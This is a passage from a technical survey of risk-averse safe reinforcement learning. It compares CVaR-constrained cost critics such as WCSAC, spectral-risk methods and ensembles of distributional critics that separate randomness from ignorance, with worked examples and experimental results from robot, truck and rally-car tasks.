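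| Cost critic | PointGoal: reward | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CarButton: reward | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.85 | 62.77 | 71.59 | 21.36 | 201.06 | 247.13 |
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 23.08 | 40.39 | 61.19 | 11.45 | 65.03 | 80.86 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 | 7.06 | 58.51 | 62.97 |
| Quantile, α = 1 | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 | 1.40 | 24.02 | 32.34 |
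| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 | 0.64 | 15.95 | 20.13 |

Only the quantile agents met their constraints in both tasks. Doing so reduced their reward, especially in CarButton, where the more cautious one earned 3% of what the unconstrained agent did. Caution can even keep an agent from completing the task. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that WCSAC took neither route to the goal in a guarded maze.

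When α = 1, the variance drops out of the Gaussian critic's formula and the constraint applies only to the mean, so the bell curve can't explain a violation. Yet the Gaussian agent's mean cost in PointGoal was 40 against a limit of 25, while the quantile agent at α = 1 met the same limit, discounted in the same way. The likely cause is the Gaussian critic's estimate of the mean. In both tasks the multipliers quickly settled at a small value, as they do when the estimated cost is below the limit, while the real cost stayed above it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the algorithm apparently treated an unsafe policy as safe and stopped improving its safety. They suspect that quantile regression helps by improving exploration and avoiding overfitting, but they didn't test this. The largest safety failure in these experiments therefore seems to come from an error in the critic's estimate of the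 mean, which no choice of α corrects.

### The risk of a step and the risk of an episode

Later researchers have kept the CVaR constraint but changed other parts of the setup. For example, Liu, Yuan and colleagues extend it to teams of robots in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*, again training the cost critic by quantile regression.

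Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, criticize WCSAC for computing a CVaR for each state and averaging over states, which can give a much lower figure than the CVaR of whole episodes. Suppose a delivery robot starts on an icy street one day in ten and is certain to incur a cost of 40 on those days, but incurs none on the others. The CVaR at 0.1 is 40 in the icy state and 0 in the dry one, so the average is 4. But the CVaR over whole days is 40, because the robot incurs that cost on every day in the worst tenth. The average would therefore satisfy a limit of 15 even though the CVaR of whole episodes exceeds it.

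Kim and colleagues tested WCSAC with a quantile critic on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. It earned the highest rewards but exceeded the cost thresholds, which they attribute to the averaging. The quantile version had stayed within its cost limit in Yang and colleagues' tests, but those used a milder risk level (0.5 rather than 0.25).

Their alternative covers a whole family of risk measures, the spectral ones, which weight the quantiles of the cost return by a function σ:

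$$R_\sigma(Z)=\int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,\sigma(u)\,du$$

The weights are never negative, increase with u, and average 1. For CVaR at 0.25, σ is 0 up to u = 0.75 and 4 beyond it, so every outcome in the worst quarter counts equally. A smooth function such as σ(u) = 4u³ puts relatively more weight on the most extreme outcomes. When Kim and colleagues trained agents under several such measures with similar average costs, the CVaR agents had the widest gap between the median cost and the 99th percentile.

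Such measures are awkward to optimise because they aren't linear. As the icy street shows, the risk of a mixture is not the average of the risks. Kim and colleagues get around this by rewriting the measure as a minimum over expected values. For CVaR the rewritten form is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_b\Big\{\,b+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-b,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

For the ten equally likely costs used earlier (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 8, 15) and α = 0.2, the expression in braces is 15 at b = 0, 11.5 at b = 8 and 12.5 at b = 10. The minimum is 11.5, the mean of the two worst costs. Once b is fixed, only an expected value remains, and expected values do average correctly over starting states. The agent must also track the cost it has already incurred, because the excess over b depends on the total cost.

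The algorithm's inner level finds the best policy for each candidate value of b, and its outer level shifts probability towards the value whose policy earns the most reward within the limits. McCarthy and colleagues describe this as linearising the risk measure and say it requires much less computation than WCSAC.

Kim and colleagues prove that their method converges to an optimal policy, but only in tabular settings, where the states and actions form a finite list. The proof doesn't cover their robot experiments, which used neural networks and, to keep the comparison with other methods fair, left the running total of costs out of the policy's and critic's inputs. In every task, the method still earned the highest reward among the algorithms that stayed within the cost thresholds. Like WCSAC, it relies on a learned quantile critic, so even an exact solution to the optimisation problem would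 not protect it from errors in the critic.

### Checking the multiplier against real costs

Keswani and colleagues address one consequence of a wrong critic directly. In WCSAC the multiplier depends on the critic's estimate, so a critic that is too optimistic keeps the penalty low, as seems to have happened in PointGoal. Their algorithm keeps a window W of the total costs of recent episodes and updates the multiplier from those:

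$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[W]-d)\big)$$

where η is the step size. If the worse half of recent episodes cost 61 on average against a limit of 25, λ rises no matter what the critic predicts.

The actor loss still multiplies λ by the critic's estimate for each action. If the critic wrongly predicts a cost of zero for driving onto the metal ramp, the penalty for that action is zero at any λ. Real costs can indicate that the agent's behaviour as a whole is too dangerous, but which actions are penalised still depends on the critic's estimates.

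The algorithm is named after Langevin dynamics, a technique that adds random noise to each training update. Keswani and colleagues apply it to an ensemble of six reward critics so that they converge to different plausible estimates, and interpret the variety as reflecting epistemic uncertainty. The policy uses only the average of the lower values from each pair of critics, with no separate term for how much the critics disagree.

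The cost critic is a single quantile network rather than an ensemble, and it learns without added noise, so it doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty. When Keswani and colleagues tried adding the noise to the cost critic, training became less stable, and in a walking task the agent was no longer reliably safe late in training. They conclude that the reward critics should drive exploration while the cost critic needs precise, stable updates.

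They compared the new algorithm with WCSAC and four other methods on ten simulated tasks, using a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. The new algorithm had the lowest mean cost in seven tasks, including one tie with WCSAC. In the walking task its cost was 5.1, against 29.1 for WCSAC. In three of the four navigation tasks, WCSAC had the lower cost but also the lower reward. In PointGoal, for instance, WCSAC had a cost of 3.2 and a reward of 5.5, while the new algorithm had a cost of 16.9 and a reward of 11.0. Both costs were well within the limit, so WCSAC's extra caution wasn't needed to satisfy the constraint.

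The same paper gives a bound on how far a critic's CVaR can be off. If δ is the root mean squared error of the predicted quantiles, the error in the CVaR is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

With δ = 2, the bound is 2.8 at α = 0.5, 6.3 at α = 0.1 and 20 at α = 0.01. An imprecise critic can therefore distort the risk estimate more at stricter risk levels. A designer could allow for this by subtracting the bound from the limit, which would lower a limit of 25 at α = 0.1 to 18.7.

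Keswani and colleagues don't apply this margin in their experiments, because calculating δ would require the true distribution. They argue that the error is small anyway, since the critic's training loss soon becomes low. But this is weak evidence, because the loss only measures how closely the critic matches bootstrapped targets, which contain its own predictions, on steps from the replay buffer. A critic can match its own targets and still mispredict real costs, especially for actions that are rare in the buffer.

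In their driving simulator test, every method stayed above the limit of 0.1 collisions or departures from the road per episode. They attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic, but they also describe the simulator's varying road layouts as a source of epistemic uncertainty. A single cost critic can't show how much of the remaining cost came from traffic and how much from roads the agent had not yet learned to drive.

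### Randomness and error in one distribution

WCSAC's constraint applies to the distribution of costs that the environment and the policy produce, but the critic only estimates that distribution. Prasad (2026) points out in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* that approximation error, bootstrapping and optimisation noise can all produce a plausible spread in the estimate that real outcomes don't have.

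The target for the Gaussian critic's variance shows how this can happen. Suppose driving onto the robot's ramp always leads to a total cost of 6. The critic correctly predicts the next step, with no variance, but gives a mean of 4 for the current one. The target for the variance is then 6² − 4² = 20, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the variance network learns this target before the mean rises, the formula gives a CVaR at 0.1 of about 11.8 for an action that always costs 6. The spurious variance disappears once the mean reaches 6. If the critic instead gives a mean of 6 for a true cost of 4, the target is −20, which is impossible for a variance.

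A quantile critic can also predict a wider spread of costs because of ignorance, even though it doesn't use this formula. Suppose there are two ramps, one where the wheels always grip, at a cost of 0, and one where they always slip, at a cost of 20. Until the network learns to distinguish the ramps, its training targets for both will be a mixture of 0 and 20. With equal numbers of each, the lower half of its quantiles settles near 0 and the upper half near 20, as they would for a single ramp that behaves at random. The CVaR at 0.1 is then 20 for both ramps. Further training could teach the network to distinguish them, but a cautious agent may stop visiting either.

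For an action the agent has never tried, the quantiles are extrapolations, and they can just as well be closely spaced and low. WCSAC has no second estimate to show that the resulting CVaR is a guess, so it affects the actor and the multiplier the same way as a well-measured one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee safety during training, and they leave using epistemic uncertainty for this to future work.

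## How can an ensemble of distributional critics separate the two uncertainties?

An ensemble of distributional critics provides the second estimate that WCSAC lacks. Each member predicts a full set of cost quantiles for the same state and action, so the predictions form a grid with one row per member and one column per quantile. The spread along a row describes how much the cost varies from run to run, while the spread down a column shows how much the members disagree about a single quantile.

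### Splitting the variance

*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Clements and colleagues, reduces this grid to two numbers. If $y_i(\theta)$ is the i-th quantile that a network with weights θ predicts, they are

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}=\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i(\theta))\big],\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}=\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i(\theta)]\big)$$

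Here θ ranges over the networks that remain plausible given the data, and the ensemble serves as a sample of them. The epistemic term is the variance across members at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric term is the variance, across quantiles, of the members' average at each quantile.

The two terms add up to the variance of the whole grid. Let $\bar y_i$ be the member average at quantile i and $\bar y$ the average of all entries. Each entry's distance from the overall average then has two parts:

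$$y_i(\theta)-\bar y=\big(y_i(\theta)-\bar y_i\big)+\big(\bar y_i-\bar y\big)$$

Squaring this gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. Within a column, the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero, so the products also average to zero. The average of the first square is the epistemic term, and the average of the second is the aleatoric term.

The table applies the split to two critics with four quantiles each.

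| Case | Critic A | Critic B | Member average | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cost | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Unlearned cost | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Some of each | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 5, 5, 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

When the cost is random, as at the drone's gap, both critics predict an even chance of 0 or 10. They match at every quantile, so all the variance lies between the quantiles. When the cost is unlearned, as on the robot's ramp, one critic predicts a fixed cost of 0 and the other a fixed cost of 10. In the last row, one critic predicts a one in four chance of a cost of 10, and the other predicts three in four.

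The pooled distribution, which mixes the members with equal weight, is the same in all three rows. It contains four 0s and four 10s, so its mean is 5, its variance is 25 and its CVaR at level 0.5 is 10. An agent that looks only at the pooled distribution can't tell the three cases apart. (RACER and another ensemble method, SENTINEL, both combine the two kinds of uncertainty in one measure of risk.)

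### Two networks instead of many

Averaging over every plausible network would take too much computation, so Clements and colleagues estimate both terms from just two networks, A and B:

$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i^A-y_i^B)^2\big],\qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}=\mathrm{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A,\,y_i^B\big)$$

The epistemic estimate is half the mean squared difference between the quantiles of networks A and B. The aleatoric estimate is the covariance of those quantiles, which measures how much they rise together. Real randomness in the cost raises the upper quantiles of both networks, while their independent errors cancel out on average.

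For the random cost in the table, the estimators give an epistemic term of 0 and an aleatoric term of 25, as before. For the unlearned cost, they give 50 and 0. The epistemic term is 50 rather than 25 because the estimator treats A and B as two draws from a larger set of plausible networks, while the table treats them as the only ones. If half of that larger set predicted 0 throughout and the other half predicted 10, two random draws would match half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, giving an estimate of 50, so the estimate would average 25.

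Using the variance of a single network's quantiles as the aleatoric estimate would take less compute, but that variance is too high on average because the network's errors also spread its quantiles out. Suppose an action's cost is always 5, but network A has seen so little data that it predicts quantiles of 3, 7, 3 and 7, while network B predicts 3, 3, 7 and 7. (A poorly trained network may output its quantiles out of order.) Each network's quantiles have a variance of 4, although the cost never varies. The covariance of the two sets is 0 and half their mean squared difference is 4, so the pair correctly assigns all of the variance to epistemic uncertainty. Clements and colleagues prove that the single-network estimate is biased upwards whenever the plausible networks differ by more than a uniform shift of all the quantiles.

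Their estimators can understate epistemic uncertainty when a network's outputs are correlated. Such a network may overestimate every quantile at once, and if A and B both do so, the difference between them will be too small. On a toy regression problem, networks with 10 neurons per layer had strongly correlated outputs and gave poor estimates. With 100 neurons per layer, the estimates came close to those of an ensemble of 20 networks.

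This bias explains why, in the cliff-edge grid, the agent that used a single network's quantile variance fell more often than the one that used the covariance. The raw variance is probably also high on the safe route until the network has learned it, so early in training the penalty doesn't clearly favour that route. Clements and colleagues trained each agent 30 times. An ordinary quantile agent fell most often, because it took the ledge and also made random exploratory moves.

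### Making unfamiliar situations stand out

Disagreement between the critics is useful only if it stays high where data is scarce. Networks with the same design and training data may extrapolate similarly. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) counters this in two ways.

The ensemble's ten members differ first in their training data. Each member has its own replay buffer, and each new experience enters each buffer with a probability of 0.5. This is a form of bootstrapping in the statistical sense of resampling data, which is unrelated to bootstrapped targets.

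Each member also has a randomised prior function, a second network with fixed random weights. The member's prediction is its trainable network's output plus the prior's output multiplied by a scale factor β.

Training adjusts only the first network. Suppose the correct value for a familiar action is 6, and the fixed parts of two members contribute 3 and −2. Training then brings the adjustable parts to 3 and 8, so both members predict 6. For an action without data, the fixed parts might contribute 7 and −4, and the adjustable parts have not been trained to compensate, so the members' predictions tend to differ. The scale β has to be large enough to create this difference, but if it is too large, it is hard to train the adjustable network to cancel the fixed one.

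Hoel and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 12-metre truck crossing a junction where obstacles hide some of the traffic. The reward is 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or near miss. The method has no separate cost critic, so it estimates uncertainty about the total return. During training, a randomly chosen ensemble member controls the truck for each episode, so differences between the members' predictions can lead to different behaviour.

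After training, the truck takes the action with the highest average prediction if that action passes two checks. The standard deviation of the member-averaged quantiles must be below an aleatoric limit, and the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions must be below an epistemic limit. If either check fails, a backup policy takes over. It stops the truck before the junction if the truck can brake in time, and otherwise follows the learned action, since stopping in the junction could cause more collisions.

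The figures below are averages over five training runs, each tested for 1,000 episodes in dense traffic of the same kind as in training.

| Aleatoric limit | Epistemic limit | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 3.0 | None | 0.6% | 33.8 s |
| 2.0 | None | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

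Adding the epistemic limit removed the remaining collisions and lengthened each crossing by 1.7 seconds. Tightening the aleatoric limit also removed them, but added 23.9 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the ensemble members still give different estimates for them. The aleatoric limit stops the truck in many situations where outcomes merely vary, while the epistemic limit identifies the few that the truck rarely encountered in training.

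But the difference between 0.3% and 0.0% is only three crossings in a thousand. A single quantile network with an aleatoric limit had 0.2% collisions at 39.2 seconds and 0.0% at 61.2 seconds, which is at least as good as the ensemble with that limit alone. So the ensemble's advantage in ordinary traffic depends on the epistemic check, and the ensemble took 96 hours to train, compared with 24 for the single quantile network.

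The epistemic check matters more in unfamiliar traffic. Hoel and colleagues raised the top speed of the other cars from 15 metres per second, the limit in training, to as much as 25. They started the truck where nothing blocked its view, so little of the risk came from hidden cars. Without an epistemic limit, collisions rose sharply with speed, but a strict limit prevented the rise. When the same test used an ensemble that predicted only mean returns, a strict limit cut collisions almost to zero, but more episodes timed out with the truck still waiting.

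### Disagreement about the shape of the distribution

The epistemic check in Ensemble Quantile Networks compares only the members' means. Suppose one critic predicts a certain cost of 5 and another predicts an even chance of 0 or 10:

5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, 0, 10, 10

Both means are 5, so this check detects no disagreement. But the CVaR at level 0.5 is 5 for one critic and 10 for the other. If the limit on that CVaR is 8, the action is safe by the first critic's estimate and unsafe by the second's. The formula of Clements and colleagues compares the critics quantile by quantile and gives an epistemic variance of 6.25. Li and colleagues also compute the spread across their cost critics at each quantile before combining the quantiles into a CVaR.

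The variance of the grid has three parts: differences between the members' means, differences between the averaged quantiles, and differences between the shapes of the members' distributions. In the "some of each" row of the earlier table, these parts are 6.25, 12.5 and 6.25. Clements and colleagues count disagreement about shape as epistemic, so their epistemic term is 12.5. Hoel and colleagues use the same aleatoric term but compare only means, so the 6.25 from shape counts towards neither of their limits.

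In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) trains agents to run local electricity grids and counts the bias described above twice. The epistemic term is the members' average squared Wasserstein distance from the distribution obtained by averaging their quantiles. (The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.) For distributions of a single quantity, this equals the term of Clements and colleagues. But the aleatoric term is the average of the members' own variances, which also includes the bias. For the same row, the aleatoric term is 18.75, so the two terms sum to 31.25, although the total variance is 25.

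An engineer can use any of these conventions with a limit tuned for it, but can't reuse that limit with another convention. Comparing only means is the riskiest choice for a safety critic with a constraint on the tail, because ensemble members can have the same mean and very different tails.

### How bootstrapped targets hide uncertainty further ahead

In the examples so far, each critic learned directly from observed cost returns. In practice, critics learn from bootstrapped targets, which include predictions of later costs that may be guesses. Suppose a robot has often driven down a corridor that ends at the untested ramp, and its current policy would continue onto the ramp. One critic predicts a cost of 0 for the ramp and another predicts 20. If both train on a shared target that uses the average, their predictions for the corridor converge to 10. The critics then no longer disagree about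 the corridor, even though the true cost of driving down it is either 0 or 20.

Clements and colleagues acknowledge this. They train both auxiliary networks on the same targets as the main agent, and describe the result as one-step uncertainty about the bootstrapped target instead of the total return. This uncertainty still identifies rarely tried actions, which is enough to guide exploration, their purpose. A safety critic needs more than one-step uncertainty, because an agent may have to turn back before it reaches the ramp. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) states the general requirement that the uncertainty of a value learned from bootstrapped targets must include the uncertainty of those targets, as well as whether training covered the state.

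One remedy is to let each member build targets from its own predictions, as Hoel and colleagues do. In the corridor, one critic then learns 0 and the other 20, so their disagreement spreads backwards from the ramp. Li and colleagues instead build shared targets by mixing and sorting the quantiles of all the cost critics, which makes learning more stable. They say the main limitation of their method is that its epistemic estimate may be unreliable, because all the critics receive highly correlated updates and may become too similar on unfamiliar inputs. They suggest randomised priors as a possible fix.

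Separate targets don't fully solve the problem. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical result by Fellows and others on Bayesian methods that learn without a model of the environment. Because these methods bootstrap, they infer uncertainty about the update rule that links one step's value to the next, rather than about the values themselves.

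### Carrying the uncertainty backwards

Another approach is to calculate how uncertainty accumulates along a route. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, proposed a recursion for it:

$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[u(s',a')\big]$$

The local term ν measures how little the agent has learned about this step. The expectation is over the likely next states and the policy's actions in them. In the corridor, ν is small, but u is large because the next state is the ramp. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is never smaller than the variance of the expected return across the environments that remain plausible. When returns are discounted, each step back multiplies the variance by γ².

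The recursion adds variances, not standard deviations, which makes a large difference on long routes. If each of ten steps has an independent epistemic variance of 0.4, the total variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. Adding the ten standard deviations would give 6.3, which is √10 times too large. Many exploration methods add a bonus at every step in this way. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that such an agent has to try the long route ten times as often as a single-step alternative before the two bonuses are equal, even when the true uncertainties are the same. A safety critic that made the same mistake would set its margins too large on long routes.

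Their own agent used a learned version of the recursion to choose what to explore. It scored higher in 51 of 57 Atari games than an agent that explored with random actions. The experiments tested exploration for reward and had no safety constraint.

The recursion can still overstate epistemic uncertainty when the environment is random. Suppose a door at the end of the corridor is open half the time, and the agent already knows this rate. An open door leads to the ramp, which has a fixed cost of either 0 or 20, and the agent considers both equally likely. A closed door forces a detour that costs 10. The expected cost of the corridor is either 5 or 15, so its epistemic variance is 25. But the recursion averages the ramp's variance of 100 with the detour's variance of 0, which gives 50.

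Luis and colleagues correct this with a different local term:

$$u(s)=\mathrm{Var}_{\bar p}\big[\bar V(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{p}\big[V^{p}(s')\big]\Big]$$

Here p is one plausible version of the environment, $V^p$ is the expected cost in it, and the bars denote averages over all plausible versions. The formula takes the variance of the average cost across possible next states and subtracts the average variance within each version. At the door, the average cost is 10 whether the door is open or closed, so the first variance is 0. Within each version, the costs are 10 and either 0 or 20, which gives a variance of 25. The local term is therefore −25, and 50 − 25 gives the correct 25. In an example from Luis and colleagues, the exact variance is 15.7, while the tightest earlier bound gives 21.3.

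*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) applies this recursion to policies that take risk into account. Its guarantee holds only if the agent has a set of plausible models of the environment and what it has to learn in one state is independent of what it has to learn in another. Independence is a natural assumption for a table with a separate entry for each state. But if ten stretches of floor are all of the same painted metal, one unknown fact about grip determines the cost of all ten. The errors in those costs are then correlated, and the correct standard deviation in the ten-step example is 6.3 after all. The recursion also tracks only the variance of the expected cost, so it doesn't pass disagreement about the shape of the distribution back to earlier states.

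### When all the critics agree and are wrong

An ensemble can also miss epistemic uncertainty because its members make the same mistake. If both critics predict 0, 0, 0, 0 for a ramp that costs 10, the epistemic variance is 0. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, address this by measuring how far the predictions are from a training target Θ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,\theta}\big[(\Theta-y_i(\theta))^2\big]=(\Theta-\bar y)^2+\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}+\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

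The new measure of epistemic uncertainty includes both the disagreement among the critics and the squared distance from the target. For the ramp, it is 100 instead of 0.

They use the measure to decide which stored experiences the agent should train on most often. The standard method prefers experiences with large prediction errors, so it keeps returning to noisy ones from which there is little left to learn. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues instead estimate how much an experience can teach. If a belief has variance E and an observation has noise of variance A, then under bell-curve assumptions one observation reduces the entropy of the belief by

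$$\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{E}{A}\right)$$

With E = 25, the new priority is about 1.63 when the noise variance is 1 but only 0.35 when it is 25. In a test with five options that had the same average reward but different amounts of noise, the standard method trained too often on the noisiest option. The new priority did almost as well as one based on the true error, which a real agent can't observe. On the 57 Atari games, an ensemble of ten quantile critics had a higher median score with the new priority than with the standard one, over three training runs per game.

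The measure would be less suitable as a safety check. Suppose both critics correctly predict 0, 0, 10, 10 for a random cost. Every observed outcome is either 0 or 10, so it lies 5 away from the mean prediction, and the supposedly epistemic measure stays at 25 forever. This does limited harm when choosing training data, because the formula divides by the aleatoric variance and the priority stays near 0.35. But an agent that refused actions with a high measure would still treat the drone's gap as unlearned after ten thousand flights. Averaging the signed errors over many outcomes before squaring would remove most of the noise, but the agent would have to experience similar situations repeatedly.

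Zhang tries to prevent false agreement during training. The loss function rewards the critics for having different mean predictions, and dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons at each pass, adds variation. Because this reward applies to the training data, it can also keep the critics' predictions different where data is plentiful. Some of the measured disagreement may then come from the loss function rather than from a lack of data.

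The resulting score was still informative on simulated grids with unusual demand, weather or sensor readings. The ensembles recognised unfamiliar episodes about as well as simple detectors that measure how far an input lies from the training data, scoring 0.971 to 0.986 against the detectors' 0.967 to 0.977, where 1 is perfect. The difference was larger in predicting harm. The ensemble's epistemic score had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the extra constraint cost that the agent incurred, compared with 0.04 to 0.11 for the detectors. Many unfamiliar inputs make no difference to the outcome, which is what the critics disagree about. However, Zhang's critics predict reward minus weighted cost, so they may also disagree because of electricity prices when the grid is in no danger. The epistemic score's correlation with lost reward was higher, at 0.61.

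When the epistemic score exceeds a limit, a conventional optimiser takes over from the learned policy. Zhang sets the limit separately for each trained ensemble because raw scores aren't comparable across ensembles. With the limit chosen to miss at most 10% of the critical states in a calibration set, the system removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in critical states but handed over control in 75.8% of test episodes. Raising the allowed miss rate to 20% reduced handovers to 61.5% of episodes and the excess cost removed to 88.0%. Much of the safety therefore came from using the optimiser instead of the learned policy.

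Other recent methods keep the learned policy in control and adjust how cautiously it acts. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) trains an ensemble of distributional critics for driving, using random masks to vary the data each critic learns from. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the divergence between the critics and aleatoric uncertainty by the variance of their distributions. The two measures then determine how much slack a safety filter has when it corrects the car's proposed action.

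*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns agents that learn from a fixed dataset, represents the ensemble's predictions in each state as a set of vectors, each with one entry per available action. Suppose the robot can choose between two ramps, and one critic predicts costs of 0 and 20 for them while another predicts 20 and 0. Choosing a ramp at random then has an expected cost of 10 whichever critic is right. If instead one critic predicted 0 for both ramps and the other predicted 20 for both, the spread for each ramp would be the same, but the expected cost of a random choice could be 20. Scoring each ramp separately would hide this difference. However the ensemble's uncertainty is represented, the split is still calculated from predictions, and Prasad's audit examines whether those predictions match real outcomes.

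## Should the critic be equally cautious about both?

An ensemble of distributional critics gives an agent two measures of uncertainty, the randomness of outcomes and the disagreement among critics, but the agent must choose a single action. A designer can penalise both equally, set a separate level of caution for each, penalise only disagreement, or penalise randomness while encouraging the agent to try actions the critics disagree about.

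### One tail for both

RACER, the rally-car method, penalises both epistemic and aleatoric risk by pooling its ensemble's predictions. Each ensemble member predicts a distribution of future returns, and the actor maximises the CVaR of an equal mixture of these distributions. RACER has no separate cost critic. In simulation, a rollover ends the episode with zero reward, so failures appear as a small cluster of low returns.

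Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled CVaR of returns is never higher than the average of the members' own CVaRs. The worst costs are the highest ones, so for costs the inequality turns round:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_{\text{pool}})\;\ge\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_m)$$

where M is the number of members. The proof is short if CVaR is written as a minimum over b, as in Kim and colleagues' method. Let b* be the value that gives the minimum for the pooled distribution. An expected value under the pool is the average of the members' expected values, so

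$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_{\text{pool}})=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big\{b^*+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_m-b^*,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Each expression in braces is at least as high as that member's own CVaR, which is the lowest value over all b.

The earlier random and unlearned costs have the same pooled CVaR of 10 at α = 0.5. For the random cost, both critics predict 0, 0, 10, 10, so their individual CVaRs average 10. For the unlearned cost, one critic predicts 0 throughout and the other 10, so their individual CVaRs average 5. Stachowicz and Levine call the difference between the pooled CVaR and this average the ensemble CVaR gap. It is 0 for the random cost and 5 for the unlearned one. An agent could use the gap to detect disagreement between critics that the pooled CVaR doesn't show. RACER's actor uses only the pooled value, so it treats the two cases alike.

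The gap can be zero even when the critics disagree. Suppose one predicts 0, 0, 5, 5 and the other 0, 0, 15, 15. Over the worse half of outcomes, the pooled CVaR and the average of the critics' CVaRs are both 10, even though one critic's CVaR is 5 and the other's is 15. The gap appears only when the critics disagree about which outcomes belong in the tail. Stachowicz and Levine give a similar counterexample for returns. They also prove that the gap can't exceed the average Wasserstein distance between the critics' tails and the pooled tail. In randomly generated mixtures of bell curves, the gap closely tracked this distance.

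With pooling, the influence of a single critic that disagrees with the rest depends on α. If one critic in ten predicts a cost of 20 with certainty and the rest predict 0, the pooled CVaR is 20 at α = 0.1 but only 4 at α = 0.5. RACER uses α = 0.1. In one simulated rollover, only one ensemble member predicted the coming failure, and the CVaR dropped at once while the mean predicted return stayed high.

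RACER also represents ignorance through an extra term in the training loss, which widens each critic's predicted distribution for actions beyond the range the agent is currently allowed to use. This suits a pooled CVaR, which responds to spread from any source. But the usual variance split would count the added spread as randomness, because it lies within each critic's own distribution.

### Widening the limits

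An agent with a penalty on disagreement could avoid driving fast forever, and so never learn whether fast driving is safe. RACER deals with this by starting at low speeds and raising the limit. It converts the actor's requested speed a into an allowed speed:

$$v=\mu+\eta\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\eta}\right)$$

Here μ is the middle of the allowed range and η is half its width. With a range of 0 to 2 metres per second, a request for 1.2 becomes almost exactly 1.2, and a request for 3 becomes 1.96. If the upper limit rises to 4, the request for 3 becomes 2.92, while the request for 1.2 barely changes. The actor can therefore still use what it has learned about slow driving.

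After each round of training, the algorithm uses the same risk measure to adjust the upper limit, moving it in the direction that improves the pooled CVaR of the resulting actions. If the critics all predict higher returns from slightly faster driving, the limit goes up. If some of them predict a rollover at that speed, the worst predicted outcomes get worse and the limit stops rising. This makes sense only if low-speed driving is fairly safe and provides data that helps the critics predict what happens at slightly higher speeds. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that some settings have no such safe region.

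On a figure-eight course, a real car trained with ordinary soft actor-critic failed four times, twice at more than 2 metres per second. With RACER it failed twice, both times at lower speeds, and ended up faster, at 3.32 metres per second instead of 2.92. Those counts are too small to say much about failure rates. The simulations give a better comparison, with five training runs of 250,000 steps for each agent:

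| Agent | Flat ground: rollovers | Final speed (m/s) | Bumpy ground: rollovers | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without changing limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |

The version without epistemic uncertainty still penalised bad tail outcomes and changed its speed limits. It had 165 fewer rollovers on flat ground than soft actor-critic, and adding epistemic uncertainty prevented another 53. Caution about ignorance therefore helped, but most of the improvement came from the other parts of the method. WCSAC's poor result is weak evidence against caution about randomness, because its Gaussian critic trained unstably.

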